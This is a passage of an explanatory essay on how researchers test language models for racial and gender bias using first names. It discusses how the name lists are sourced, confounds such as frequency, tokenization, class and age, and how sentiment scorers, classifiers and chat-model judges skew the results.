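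Here $n$ is the name, $g$ is the group of interest, and the sum runs over all groups $h$. Suppose 30 in every 10,000 Black people are named Kelmar, an invented name, and 5 in every 10,000 other people are. The table gives the probability for a million people with the racial mix of each source.

| | Voter files | Mortgage applications |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 218,000 | 42,000 |
| Black people named Kelmar | 654 | 126 |
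| Other people | 782,000 | 958,000 |
| Other people named Kelmar | 391 | 479 |
| Probability that a Kelmar is Black | 62.6% | 20.8% |

A researcher who counts a name as Black if more than half of its bearers are Black would include Kelmar when using voter files but reject it when using mortgage data, although parents' naming habits are the same in both. Rosenman and colleagues suspect that their own figures for Black people are slightly too high and the mortgage figures too low. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing how common the name is within each group, since Kelmar is six times as common among Black people in both sources.

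Tzioumis checked the list against 20,000 applications from another lender and found that most of the Black applicants had first names whose bearers were less than 20 per cent Black in the original data. The low share of Black applicants in the original data also affects this finding, because the percentages would be higher if that share were larger. Even so, many Black Americans have names that a list of distinctively Black names would omit.

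### Why strict cut-offs favour rare names

People of every race use the most common names, so a strict cut-off for the share of a name's bearers who belong to one race removes those names first. Rare names can then rank highest by chance, because their shares are calculated from few people. Rosenman and colleagues combined seven voter files per state, so someone registered throughout counts seven times. They kept names that appear at least 25 times, a threshold that four such voters with the same name can meet. Of their first names, 42.8 per cent appear 25 to 49 times.

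Suppose 80 per cent of people with a certain name are Black. If the files include only four people with that name, the chance that all four are Black is $0.8^4$, or 41 per cent, and the name would then be listed as 100 per cent Black. With a hundred people, this would almost never happen. Sorting names by percentage therefore favours names that few people in the files have.

The mortgage list has a similar tilt toward names whose bearers all belong to one group. Tzioumis normally required 30 observations of a name but accepted as few as 15 if every bearer belonged to the same group. Tomislav, with 16 applicants, is on the list only because all of them were White.

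An and Rudinger guarded against this by requiring each name to appear at least 200 times in the voter data, and they set the racial cut-off at only 50 per cent. Even with this low cut-off, only 5,748 names remained, about 4 per cent of the dictionary. No name met the criteria for American Indians or Alaska Natives. The low cut-off also means that nearly half the people with a "Black" name may not be Black.

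### Three name lists and four kinds of cue

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether names lead to the same conclusions as other signals of race and gender. They gave 14.8 million prompts to three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. In each prompt, a user asks whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether the way someone treated them was illegal. The model must reply with yes, no or a dollar figure, and the right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender.

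The researchers signalled the user's identity in four ways. In some prompts, a line of stored memory before the question gave the user's name, such as Tyrone, or stated their race or gender. Other prompts began with an earlier conversation between a Black or White user and a chatbot. For the fourth cue, the researchers translated the question into African American Vernacular English.

The three name lists come from voter files, mortgage data and the Elder and Hayes survey. Each list has the 50 names most strongly associated with each of four groups: Black men, Black women, White men and White women. No name is in all three lists for any group. The voter-file list shares no Black names with the other two, and at most two names per group for White men and White women. The survey and mortgage lists share 17 names for Black men and 17 for Black women, but no White names.

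The table gives a few names from each list. Its last two columns show how often, in per cent, two of the models guessed that a user with one of the Black names was Black.

| Source | Some Black names | Some White names | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter files | Jadarius, Tyquan, Shaquana, Tyeshia | Kacper, Stryker, Gittel, Oakleigh | 11.2 | 35.6 |
| Mortgage applications | Cleveland, Percy, Hattie, Mamie | Athanasios, Shlomo, Bronwyn, Liesl | 4.7 | 11.9 |
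| Survey | Jamal, Tyrone, Ebony, Naomi | Brian, Greg, Karen, Molly | 4.7 | 8.6 |

OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from a name. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified the user's race correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, and OLMo 2 did so 65.1 per cent of the time. A list of names can therefore be a weak signal of race. For GPT-5.2, the voter-file names were about four times as effective as the survey names.

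Some entries are odd. The White male names in the mortgage list include "Micahel", almost certainly a misspelling of Michael. The survey's Black female names include Leticia, Mayra and Noemi, which are better known as Spanish names. Always taking 50 names means including doubtful ones when a source has too few clear cases.

Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue changed the answer to each prompt, then correlated these changes between cues. The correlation between the three name lists was about 0.99, but changes caused by Black names and by White names were also correlated at about 0.99. Most of the change must therefore have come from adding a name of any kind. The choice of list could still matter, because the three lists could disagree about a small racial gap.

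Different kinds of cue for the same racial group agreed less well, and the choice of cue affected the results more than the race it signalled. Names and explicit statements had a correlation of about 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated at about 0.7 with the other cues, and dialect at about 0.49.

The conclusions about bias also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight. Tonneau and colleagues then took the conclusion that most cues supported as the reference for each combination. A test with a single cue would have reached a different conclusion in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. Names rarely led to a different conclusion from the majority, but for race, dialect did so in six of the nine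 combinations and earlier conversations in five.

These gaps were mostly small. OLMo 2's salary recommendations, for instance, ranged from 8 per cent lower for Black users to 0.6 per cent higher, depending on the cue. The 8 per cent gap came from dialect, but OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in the dialect was Black, so the grammar itself may have changed the answers. The experiment also had no White counterpart to the dialect and compared it with standard English instead.

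How strongly a model associates a cue with race also seems to matter. With other factors held constant, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more to users it had guessed were Black than to those it had guessed were White. The difference between users with Black and White cues was only about $240. A test may therefore find no racial gap because the model didn't associate the names with race. The experiment allowed only one-word or one-number answers, so it doesn't show whether different cues would also produce conflicting results for the tone of longer texts.

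### Frequency and tokens

Even names that signal race clearly can differ in other ways that affect a model, such as how often they occur in the training text. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) found that names used mainly by women or by people who aren't White were rarer in the training text of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet.

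The models also processed rare names differently. A model represents a word as a list of numbers, which it adjusts for each sentence. For rare names, the adjusted numbers were more similar across sentences, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.763 between a name's frequency and this similarity. They were also further from the model's initial numbers, with a correlation of up to 0.702 between frequency and closeness to those initial numbers. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that the models had overfitted to the few contexts in which these names appeared in training.

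One study found a correlation of 0.492 in BERT between a name's frequency and its score for racial bias, with rarer minority names more associated with unpleasant words. The correlation doesn't show whether rarity causes the unpleasant association or only accompanies it. A completion test that compares Lakisha with Emily has the same problem. Comparing rare Black names with equally rare White ones, such as Kacper, would help, although a name's frequency among voters is only a rough guide to its frequency on the web.

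Rare names are also more likely to be split into several tokens. An and Rudinger tried to separate this effect from the effects of race and gender, using multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. They sorted 686 names by race, gender and number of tokens, then put them into millions of questions with machine-written wrong answers. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. When the name was Nichelle, for example, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457.

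Repeating this for 736 words gave each name a profile. If a model treats two groups of names alike, a simple classifier that sorts the profiles into groups should be right about half the time. For BERT, it was right nearly every time in most comparisons. This held for Black and White women's names of one token each, and for names of the same race and gender that differed in their number of tokens. But the classifier couldn't separate one-token Asian men's names from one-token Asian women's names. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

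Both race and token count therefore seem to be related to how a model treats a name. But one-token names are generally more frequent in the training text, and the experiment did not control for frequency, so frequency may explain part of the token effect. The classifier also shows only that two groups differ, not which group the model associates with worse things.

More recent models still split names unevenly. Nayeem and Rafiei checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter file against 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. DeepSeek's tokenizer kept the fewest names whole, 4,998, and the one used by Aya kept the most, 20,020. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear race and sex, 64.8 per cent of White men's names were kept whole by at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1 per cent of Black women's. Even among names of equal length and frequency among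 voters, Black names had less than half the odds of White names of being kept whole.

In an experiment with matched pairs of names, the names that the tokenizer kept whole were usually closer to words for competence, but also to words for illness and worry. The differences for hiring and for medical concern had reversed by the last stage of the models' computation. These results don't show which kind of name would lead to more negative text.

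### Class, age and fame

Names can also suggest social class. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people are less likely to recognise a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers often choose it (Jalen, Nia) than if less educated mothers choose it more often (DaShawn, Tanisha). A list limited to names that people readily recognise as Black may therefore lean toward lower-class names.

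Bertrand and Mullainathan saw little evidence that the employers in their audit inferred class from names. After five surveys with about 11,500 respondents in total, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* that people do infer class from such names. Some earlier researchers had relied on demographic data about people with those names, but Crabtree and colleagues point out that the public often misjudges economic reality. Language models learn from what people write, so they may pick up the same mistaken ideas. A completion test could check for a class effect by including both Tanisha and Nia, and White names from different social classes.

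Names go in and out of fashion, so they also suggest an age. The Black women's names that Tonneau and colleagues took from the mortgage data include Bessie, Hattie, Mamie and Minnie, which most Americans would associate with an earlier century. The White women's names from the same source include Krysta, Kayleen and Kristyn. A model might write about Hattie as someone from the distant past, and a difference in tone between the two lists could come from that rather than race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from births in the 1970s, so Lakisha and Emily now suggest women of about 50.

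Fame is a problem mainly for lists of familiar names. The survey list's names for White men include Bill and Chuck, two of the politicians' names in GPT-2's top tens. The mortgage list's names for Black men include Cleveland, Prince and Napoleon. Such names do little harm in a line like "User name is Cleveland", but a model could easily continue "Cleveland is a" with a description of the city. Very rare names avoid this problem, but they bring larger differences in frequency and tokens.

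### A forced choice between two names

Bhetwal and colleagues tried to measure several of these influences at once by asking models which of two names fitted a sentence better. They drew names from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the pairs had names of the same sex from different decades, and the other half had a man's and a woman's name from the same decade. The design therefore controlled gender and age directly. Popularity and race varied with whichever names they drew, and the researchers separated the effects of these two afterwards with a statistical model.

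The abstract mentions six models, but the tables list five. Five must be right, since there are 60,000 answers per model and 300,000 in total. The tables also differ on two of the models. One lists Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, while the other lists Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Gemma 2 with 9 billion.

Here are the estimated effects in log-odds. A positive number means that the model tended to choose the name with that attribute.

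| Model | Male | Older | More popular | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | −0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Llama | −0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

All five models preferred women's names. Mistral's preference was the strongest, at odds of about 2.2 to 1. Gender had the largest effect in every model except Phi, where age and popularity mattered more. The preference for older names isn't necessarily a bias, because some of the 30 sentences concern a 45th birthday or a 20-year school reunion, and a name from the 1980s is a better guess for those.

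The small effect of race may be due to the choice of names. Distinctively Black names are probably scarce among the 500 most popular, so most pairs would have differed little in the race they suggest. The study can't rule out a larger effect for names such as Lakisha or Jadarius.

Bhetwal and colleagues also concluded that the number of tokens was unimportant, and left it out of their statistical model, because a chart showed about the same average length for names the models chose often and names they chose rarely. The chart is weaker evidence than a comparison of matched pairs, and popular names are mostly short and well covered by tokenizers' vocabularies. Their conclusion therefore doesn't contradict the results for less common names.

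### Names and the people who have them

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, object more basically that names are poor stand-ins for people's identities. Nobody can know how often a name-based label is wrong without asking the people concerned. They cite Lockhart and colleagues (2023), who asked nearly 20,000 people who had written social science articles how they identified. Programs that infer gender or race from names had error rates between 4.6 and 86 per cent. They misclassified 55 to 75 per cent of people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African, but less than 10 per cent of those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean.

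Gender labels are less accurate for ambiguous names. If 60 per cent of people with a name are women, labelling everyone with that name female mislabels the other 40 per cent. Leaving the name out avoids the error but changes who is in the study.

Defenders of name tests can reply that the people in the prompts are imaginary. "Lakisha is a" doesn't refer to a real person whose race the researcher could get wrong. The test measures only how the model responds to what the name suggests, so a White man called Tyrone would get the same completions as a Black man called Tyrone.

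Gautam and colleagues accept much of this. They consider it legitimate to study what a model associates with a name, including a gender, and whether people make the same association. They call it only marginally acceptable to use imaginary people to draw broader conclusions about gender bias, because doing so reinforces the idea that a name reveals who someone is. They reject any conclusion about real people based only on their names.

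The reply therefore holds only for a narrowly worded conclusion. A researcher can report that a model writes more negatively after names that Americans associate with Black women. The claim that the model treats Black women worse is broader, because many Black women have names that don't suggest their race, and a model may infer their identity from other cues or not at all.

A name's associations also depend on the country. Nicola and Andrea are usually men's names in Italy and women's names in Germany. Germans associate Kevin with a lower social class, which an American list wouldn't record. Many Chinese names lose their association with a gender when written in Roman letters, and some Chinese speakers use English words such as Billboard or Cloud as names. The main completion tests and the studies of frequency, tokens and cues all use American names, so a developer can't assume that the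 results apply to users elsewhere.

These studies tend to leave out unisex names such as Alex because researchers pick names that clearly suggest one gender. But a researcher could use a unisex name to test the effect of pronouns, by keeping Alex in every prompt and changing only "he" to "she". The name's frequency, its tokens, and the class and age it suggests would stay the same, so any consistent difference in tone would come from the pronoun.

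## How sentiment scorers distort the result

Even with well-matched names, the result depends on the program that rates the completions. Researchers have used word lists, classifiers trained on texts that people had rated, and chat models asked to rate the text. All of them make mistakes. If these affect every name equally, they make a real difference harder to detect, but a program whose mistakes depend on the name can produce a gap that isn't in the text.

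### Counting words

The simplest scorer is a word counter like the one in the DeepMind study, which scores a text as $p/(p+n)$, where $p$ and $n are the numbers of positive and negative words. Suppose the word list has "kind" and "honest" as positive and "terrible" as negative. The invented completion "Olsette is a kind and honest neighbour with a terrible temper" then scores 2/(2+1), or 0.67, which seems reasonable. But "Olsette was never kind or honest to anyone" has two positive words and no negative ones, so it scores 1, the highest possible score. A long neutral text with a single "nice" also scores 1.

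VADER, the scorer used for BOLD and Llama 2, corrects some of this. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, gave it five rules for how grammar and emphasis change a word's force. As VADER's *About the Scoring* explains, the program then normalises $x$, the sum of the adjusted ratings:

$$C = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 15}}$$

A sample sentence in VADER's *Python Code Example* describes VADER as "smart, handsome, and funny". The ratings of the three adjectives add up to 5.8, which VADER converts to a score of 0.83. If the description is changed to "not smart, handsome, nor funny", the negation rule reverses the sign of each rating and shrinks it by about a quarter, and the score drops to −0.74.

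The formula also makes scores depend on length. Doubling the amount of praise in the same tone raises the total to 11.6 and the score to 0.95, so long completions tend to score closer to −1 or 1 even if no sentence in them is extreme. VADER scores for texts of 50 and 150 tokens therefore aren't comparable.

Hutto and Gilbert designed VADER for social media. On tweets, it had an $F_1$ score of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters, but it may be less accurate on completions that read like news or biography. Its scores vary little across uniformly polite text, such as résumé summaries.

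Even a word list can assign sentiment to a name, because some names are also ordinary words. If a researcher scores the stub together with the completion, names like Joy and Grace may raise the score of every text they appear in. Words for social groups can lower scores. *Automated Ableism* (2023) reports that adding terms for disabled people to a sentence lowered its score by 0.25 in VADER and by 0.21 in TextBlob, another rule-based scorer.

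### Classifiers that react to the name

A trained classifier processes the whole sentence, so it is more likely to score "never kind or honest" as negative. But if a name often appears in unpleasant texts in its training data, the name itself can lower the score.

Let $s(c,a)$ be the score of completion $c$ when the name in it is $a$, and let $E_a$ be the average over the completions that the model wrote for $a$. The difference between two names then splits into two parts:

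$$E_a[s(c,a)] - E_b[s(c,b)] = \underbrace{E_a[s(c,a)] - E_b[s(c,a)]}_{\text{difference in the texts}} + \underbrace{E_b[s(c,a) - s(c,b)]}_{\text{scorer's reaction to the name}}$$

A researcher can estimate how much a name itself affects the sentiment score by swapping the names in finished completions and scoring them again. This takes little compute because the language model doesn't have to generate any new text.

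Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) made a similar swap on a large scale in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They helped run a competition in which 50 teams built programs to rate the emotion in tweets, and they asked the teams to rate 8,640 extra sentences without telling them why. The sentences, such as "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking", came from eleven templates. To test for racial bias, they compared the average score for 20 African-American names with that for 20 European-American names in 144 versions of the templates. They used a strict significance threshold because they were running 438 tests.

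| What the program rated | Submissions | Higher for Black names | Higher for White names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 46 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 46 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 45 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sentiment (higher is more positive) | 36 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most programs rated the same sentence as angrier, sadder and less joyful when it contained a Black name. Only 36 of the 219 submissions rated sentiment itself, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the number of sentiment systems tested, but the direction of the bias is clear in all five tasks.

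The differences were small. In the 29 sentiment programs that favoured White names, the average difference was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, counting only the sentences on which White names scored higher. For gender, 22 of the 36 programs rated sentences about women as more positive, and 9 rated sentences about men as more positive. The gender comparison also used phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad", and across all 219 submissions the difference for a single pair of sentences reached 0.34.

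Kiritchenko and Mohammad couldn't tell where the bias came from. Their own baseline program, which learned only from single words in the competition's tweets, showed almost no racial difference, and the small difference it did show favoured Black names on sentiment. The additional materials other teams used, such as word embeddings and ready-made lists of emotion words, are therefore plausible sources of the bias. Accuracy didn't prevent bias, since most programs without a significant difference did poorly on the tweets.

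A shift of 0.011 would be hard to detect in the 2020 name ranking, where sampling error could be as high as 0.067. It matters more in a large study such as the DeepMind experiment. With 170,000 completions per gender, sampling error almost disappears, but the shift caused by the scorer stays the same size.

Names of famous people have a stronger effect. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, tested a sentiment model and a toxicity model, both based on neural networks. Both models scored a sentence made up of "I hate" and the name of a singer. The table lists four singers, starting with the one whose sentence got the most negative sentiment:

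| Singer | Sentiment (−1 to 1) | Toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rihanna | −0.60 | 0.69 |
| Taylor Swift | −0.40 | 0.74 |
| Justin Timberlake | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| Katy Perry | −0.10 | 0.80 |

The Rihanna sentence scores as the least toxic of the four but also the most negative, so the two models give conflicting results about which name makes the sentence worse.

For the main experiment, the researchers drew 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, including Reddit and politicians' Facebook pages. They replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, chosen by how often their Wikipedia pages were edited. The gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same comment with different names averaged 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment and 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity. Depending on the cutoff, roughly 10 to 40 per cent of the comments labelled toxic could change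 label when a name replaced the pronoun.

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of names tried, so the standard deviation is a fairer summary. For sentiment it was 0.070 to 0.083 per comment, or 0.035 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. The real spread between names in GPT2-small is probably between 0.029 and 0.050. The comparison is rough, because a name's effect on the score varies between sentences and partly averages out over many completions. Even so, including the name in the scored text could account for a noticeable part of a ranking headed by Bernie and Donald.

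Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that a name sometimes ought to change the score, since comparing a man to Hitler means something different from comparing him to Gandhi. This reasoning applies less to "Jake" and "Jamal", which carry no such meaning.

Classifiers built on pre-trained language models seem to do better, but they are still biased. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews in English, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. It then tested them by swapping words that indicate gender in all five languages, and words that indicate race or immigrant background in all but Chinese. The Spanish test of immigrant background used names. Overall, the pre-trained classifiers were less biased than simple ones based only on which words occur. Their errors also differed. When a German sentence mentioned a minority,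 the simple classifier tended to change its rating from "very positive" to "very negative", while the pre-trained one more often changed from neutral to negative. The pre-trained classifier also made more errors in the opposite direction, which partly cancel out in an average.

### Hiding the name

The obvious remedy is to replace the name with a placeholder before scoring, so that the score can't depend on whether the name is Lakisha or Emily. Dhamala and colleagues did this, using "Person" as the placeholder.

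If the given name is hidden, a sentiment scorer can still react to the rest of the text, including the pronouns "he" and "she", words such as "actress" and "widow", the person's surname, and the names of other people and places. In GPT-2's text about Bernie, hiding "Bernie" would leave "Trump" in the passage. Replacing every pronoun with "they" removes another cue, but the verbs then need correcting, and in a text with two people it may no longer be clear who did what.

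Some of the differences that remain after masking the given name belong in the score. If a model describes women as widowed more often than men, its completions do differ by gender. But a scorer may also give a text a lower score because of a harmless word, such as the name of a neighbourhood, and masking the given name doesn't prevent this.

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over many swapped names. A researcher could put the same $K$ names into every finished completion:

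$$\bar s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(c, n_k)$$

Averaging each completion's score over the same $K$ substituted names prevents a scorer's bias against any one name from favouring one group of completions over another. The sentences also stay natural, whereas masking produces odd phrases such as "Person is a nurse", which may rarely have appeared in the classifier's training data. Substitution requires $K$ times as much scoring, and the names have to fit the pronouns. Like masking, it leaves the other cues in place.

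### Chat models as judges

Researchers increasingly use a chat model to rate texts, because it needs no special training and can answer a specific question, such as whether the text is unfavourable to the person it describes. However, the chat model has learned from the same kind of text as the model under test, and names affect its ratings too.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, published in March 2026, Törnberg tested 19 chat models from nine organisations on 211 short biographical texts. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the people in the texts, such as whether they were aggressive, intelligent or hireable. Each comparison used the same text with two names of the same gender from the list of 200, one White and the other Black, Arab, Asian or Hispanic. The experiment produced about four million answers. The table shows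 some of the average differences in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

| Names compared with White names | Judgement | Difference | Models that agree on the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 of 19 |
| Black | Warm | −2.3 | 18 of 19 |
| Black | Aggressive | +1.2 | 18 of 19 |
| Black | Hireable | +3.1 | 19 of 19 |
| Arab | Hireable | +7.6 | 19 of 19 |
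| Asian | Intelligent | +4.3 | 17 of 19 |
| Asian | Confident | −3.6 | 18 of 19 |
| Hispanic | Poor | +2.2 | 18 of 19 |

Most of these differences are too small to establish for any one model. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and group, 116 were significant after correction for multiple testing, and for "aggressive" with Black names the difference was significant in only one model. Törnberg relies instead on the agreement between models. That agreement is informative, but it is weaker evidence than 19 independent confirmations would be, because the models judged the same texts and names and probably learned from much of the same web text.

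The texts also gave the judges very little information. In the printed example, a person says hello, gives a name and adds, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Nothing in it indicates whether the person is aggressive, so the name may influence the judges more than it would in a completion that describes someone fighting in a bar.

None of the 39 questions asks for overall sentiment, but the mixed results suggest that a broad score could hide bias. A judge who finds people with Arab names more hireable but less warm could give them an average rating that looks fair.

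In a second experiment, Törnberg wrote each text in both standard American English and African American Vernacular English, with the same content and no label for race. The dialect versions got "yes" for professional tone 77 percentage points less often than the standard versions, for anger 15 points more often, and for toxicity 9 points more often. Formality is arguably part of what "professional tone" means, so that gap is hard to interpret. The differences for anger and toxicity are more troubling, because both versions made the same complaint. If a language model wrote more dialect after some names than after others, a judge of this kind would rate those texts worse even with every name masked.

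Politicians' names shift the scorers' labels further. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) selected 450 sentences from European news reports that would make sense about almost any politician. A third were negative about the person mentioned, a third neutral and a third positive. The researchers inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into these sentences and had seven chat models label the sentiment toward each politician in six languages, producing nearly 25 million labels.

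They measured inconsistency by the entropy of the labels for each sentence:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p_y \log p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the share of names that received label $y$. Entropy is zero if every politician's name gets the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. It was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language.

With labels worth −1, 0 and 1, the average score was 0.13 for John F. Kennedy and −0.23 for Donald Trump, a gap of 0.36 for identical sentences. Adolf Hitler averaged −0.81, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Jacinda Ardern 0.12. Le Pen's score may be partly due to the instructions, because one of their nine worked examples was a sentence about her labelled "negative". The models generally rated left-wing and centrist politicians above right-wing and far-right ones, and this pattern was stronger in the larger models.

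The researchers then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the political pattern disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The remaining differences were small but not random. Female names averaged 0.03 and male names −0.01. The lowest score was −0.057, and several of the lowest went to invented men called Vladimir or Boris.

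In a completion test, one famous person can therefore affect the result twice. GPT-2 may write about Trump after "Donald is a", and a judge may then rate that text lower than it would rate the same words about someone else. Elbouanani and colleagues used politicians' full names, however, so "Donald" alone could have a weaker effect.

### Sad sentences and disrespectful ones

Even a scorer that ignored names would measure a text's tone, which isn't the same as how the text presents a person. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced regard in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* to measure the latter. In their example "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", the sentiment is positive but the regard for XYZ is negative. A sentence can also be sad but respectful, as in "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone".

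The instructions to human raters draw quite a fine distinction. Being murdered by a neighbour doesn't reflect on a person's character, so it doesn't affect regard. Being laid off usually doesn't either, but being fired does, because it suggests that the person did something wrong. By this standard, losing her house in a fire doesn't lower a reader's regard for a widow.

Sheng and colleagues had three people rate each of 360 machine-written sentences, with the group's name replaced by "XYZ". The sentences began with phrases about respect ("XYZ was known for") or occupation ("XYZ worked as"). The raters' agreement on positive, neutral and negative labels was 0.67 for regard and 0.60 for sentiment, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can judge regard at least as reliably as sentiment. The table shows the rank correlations between the ratings.

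| Ratings compared | Respect | Occupation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Sentences about respect contain many adjectives, and their sentiment and regard nearly coincide. Sentences about work are often neutral in wording even when the job is disreputable. VADER rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, and so did a second scorer. The stub "[NAME] is a" invites an occupation, so its completions are prone to the same problem. The correlations between sentiment and regard may also be too high, because the researchers used VADER to pick equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. That selection left out sentences VADER scores as neutral, like the one about the pimp.

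One regard classifier, based on BERT, was right about 79 per cent of the time, at least 20 points better than the alternatives, but it was trained on only 212 sentences and tested on 30. With so few test sentences, the true accuracy could easily be 15 points higher or lower. A regard classifier may also have learned associations with names, so it needs the same swap test as any other scorer.

With this classifier, they scored GPT-2's completions for six groups, using 500 completions per group for each of two types of phrase, respect and occupation. The prompts named the groups outright, as in "The Black person worked as". The results appear only as charts. With both types of phrase, regard was more often negative for Black people than for White people, and for gay people than for straight people. It was more often negative for men than for women with respect phrases, and for women than for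 men with occupation phrases, where the word "prostitute" came up often. In most comparisons, regard showed a larger gap in negative scores between groups than VADER did, so a test that relies on sentiment may understate the bias.

### When two scorers disagree

The choice of scorer can determine which group appears to be treated worse. Akyürek and colleagues compared several scorers on GPT-3 completions, using BOLD's prompts and simple templates such as "The woman is the most". The table gives their ratios of women's scores to men's. A ratio above 1 means more toxicity, better regard or more positive sentiment for women.

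| Prompts | Temperature and length | Toxicity, Detoxify | Toxicity, Perspective | Regard | Sentiment, VADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.0, 10 tokens | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| BOLD | 0.6, 30 tokens | 1.61 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Templates | 1.0, 10 tokens | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Templates | 0.6, 30 tokens | 1.88 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 1.07 |

On BOLD's prompts, the free program Detoxify rated the texts about women much more toxic than those about men, while Google's Perspective service rated them less toxic. The two scorers agreed on the templates. Anyone who had used BOLD with only one of them would have drawn a firm conclusion whose direction depended on which scorer they chose.

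Akyürek and colleagues also report a reversal for sentiment in GPT-2, with a ratio of 1.03 from VADER and 0.94 from a second scorer. That result is doubtful because the link for the second scorer leads to a model trained on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset with no sentiment labels. The disagreement over toxicity is much better evidence.

Ratios also become unstable when the averages are close to zero. Averages of 0.04 and 0.02 give a ratio of 2, while 0.54 and 0.52 give 1.04, though the difference is the same. A similar effect may explain why GPT-2's completions for BOLD's prompts about Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as those about Hinduism at ten tokens, but only 3.8 times as toxic at forty. With the simple templates, the ratio for women and men also varied, from 0.82 to 1.65, depending on length and on how many candidate texts GPT-2 kept while searching for a likely continuation.

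Some high toxicity scores had little to do with the group in the prompt. One completion about a bride describes a man raping her and scored 0.98. In another, about "the ladies", the insult targets an unnamed man. Regard would separate these cases better than toxicity does, if the scorer correctly identifies each person's role.

Akyürek and colleagues recommend publishing a grid of results for several scorers, prompt sets and sampling settings, with human ratings for part of the texts. The column for human ratings in their own example is empty. Unlike the DeepMind study's check on 100 sentences, such ratings should test whether the scorer's errors differ between groups. If $h$ is the human rating of a masked text and $s$ the scorer's, the quantity to estimate is

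$$D = \overline{(s-h)}_A - \overline{(s-h)}_B$$

where the bars are averages over the completions for groups $A$ and $B$. Small values of $D$ are expensive to detect. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, finding a shift of 0.011 with the usual 80 per cent chance takes about 8,100 rated texts per group. Swapping the names in finished completions needs far fewer texts and no human raters, because each text serves as its own control, though it detects only the scorer's reaction to the name itself.

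## Name tests on chat models that write stories, profiles and summaries

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it completes the stub "Donald is a". A chat program presents the same words to the model as a user's message, and the model replies. It may finish the sentence, ask which Donald the user means, or list several famous ones. The sentiment of a request for clarification doesn't measure how the model portrays Donald.

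Even when a chat model finishes the sentence, the result is likely to be pleasant, so a negativity score has few hostile texts to detect. Developers train these models to give replies that people rate as helpful and inoffensive. In Meta's BOLD results, chat training made texts about both actors and actresses more positive.

Researchers who test chat models therefore ask for something a user might want, such as a story, a profile, a reference letter or a summary of a résumé. They still swap the names and compare the results, but the name is now one detail in a longer prompt, and the other instructions also affect the tone.

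### Two chatbots introduce themselves

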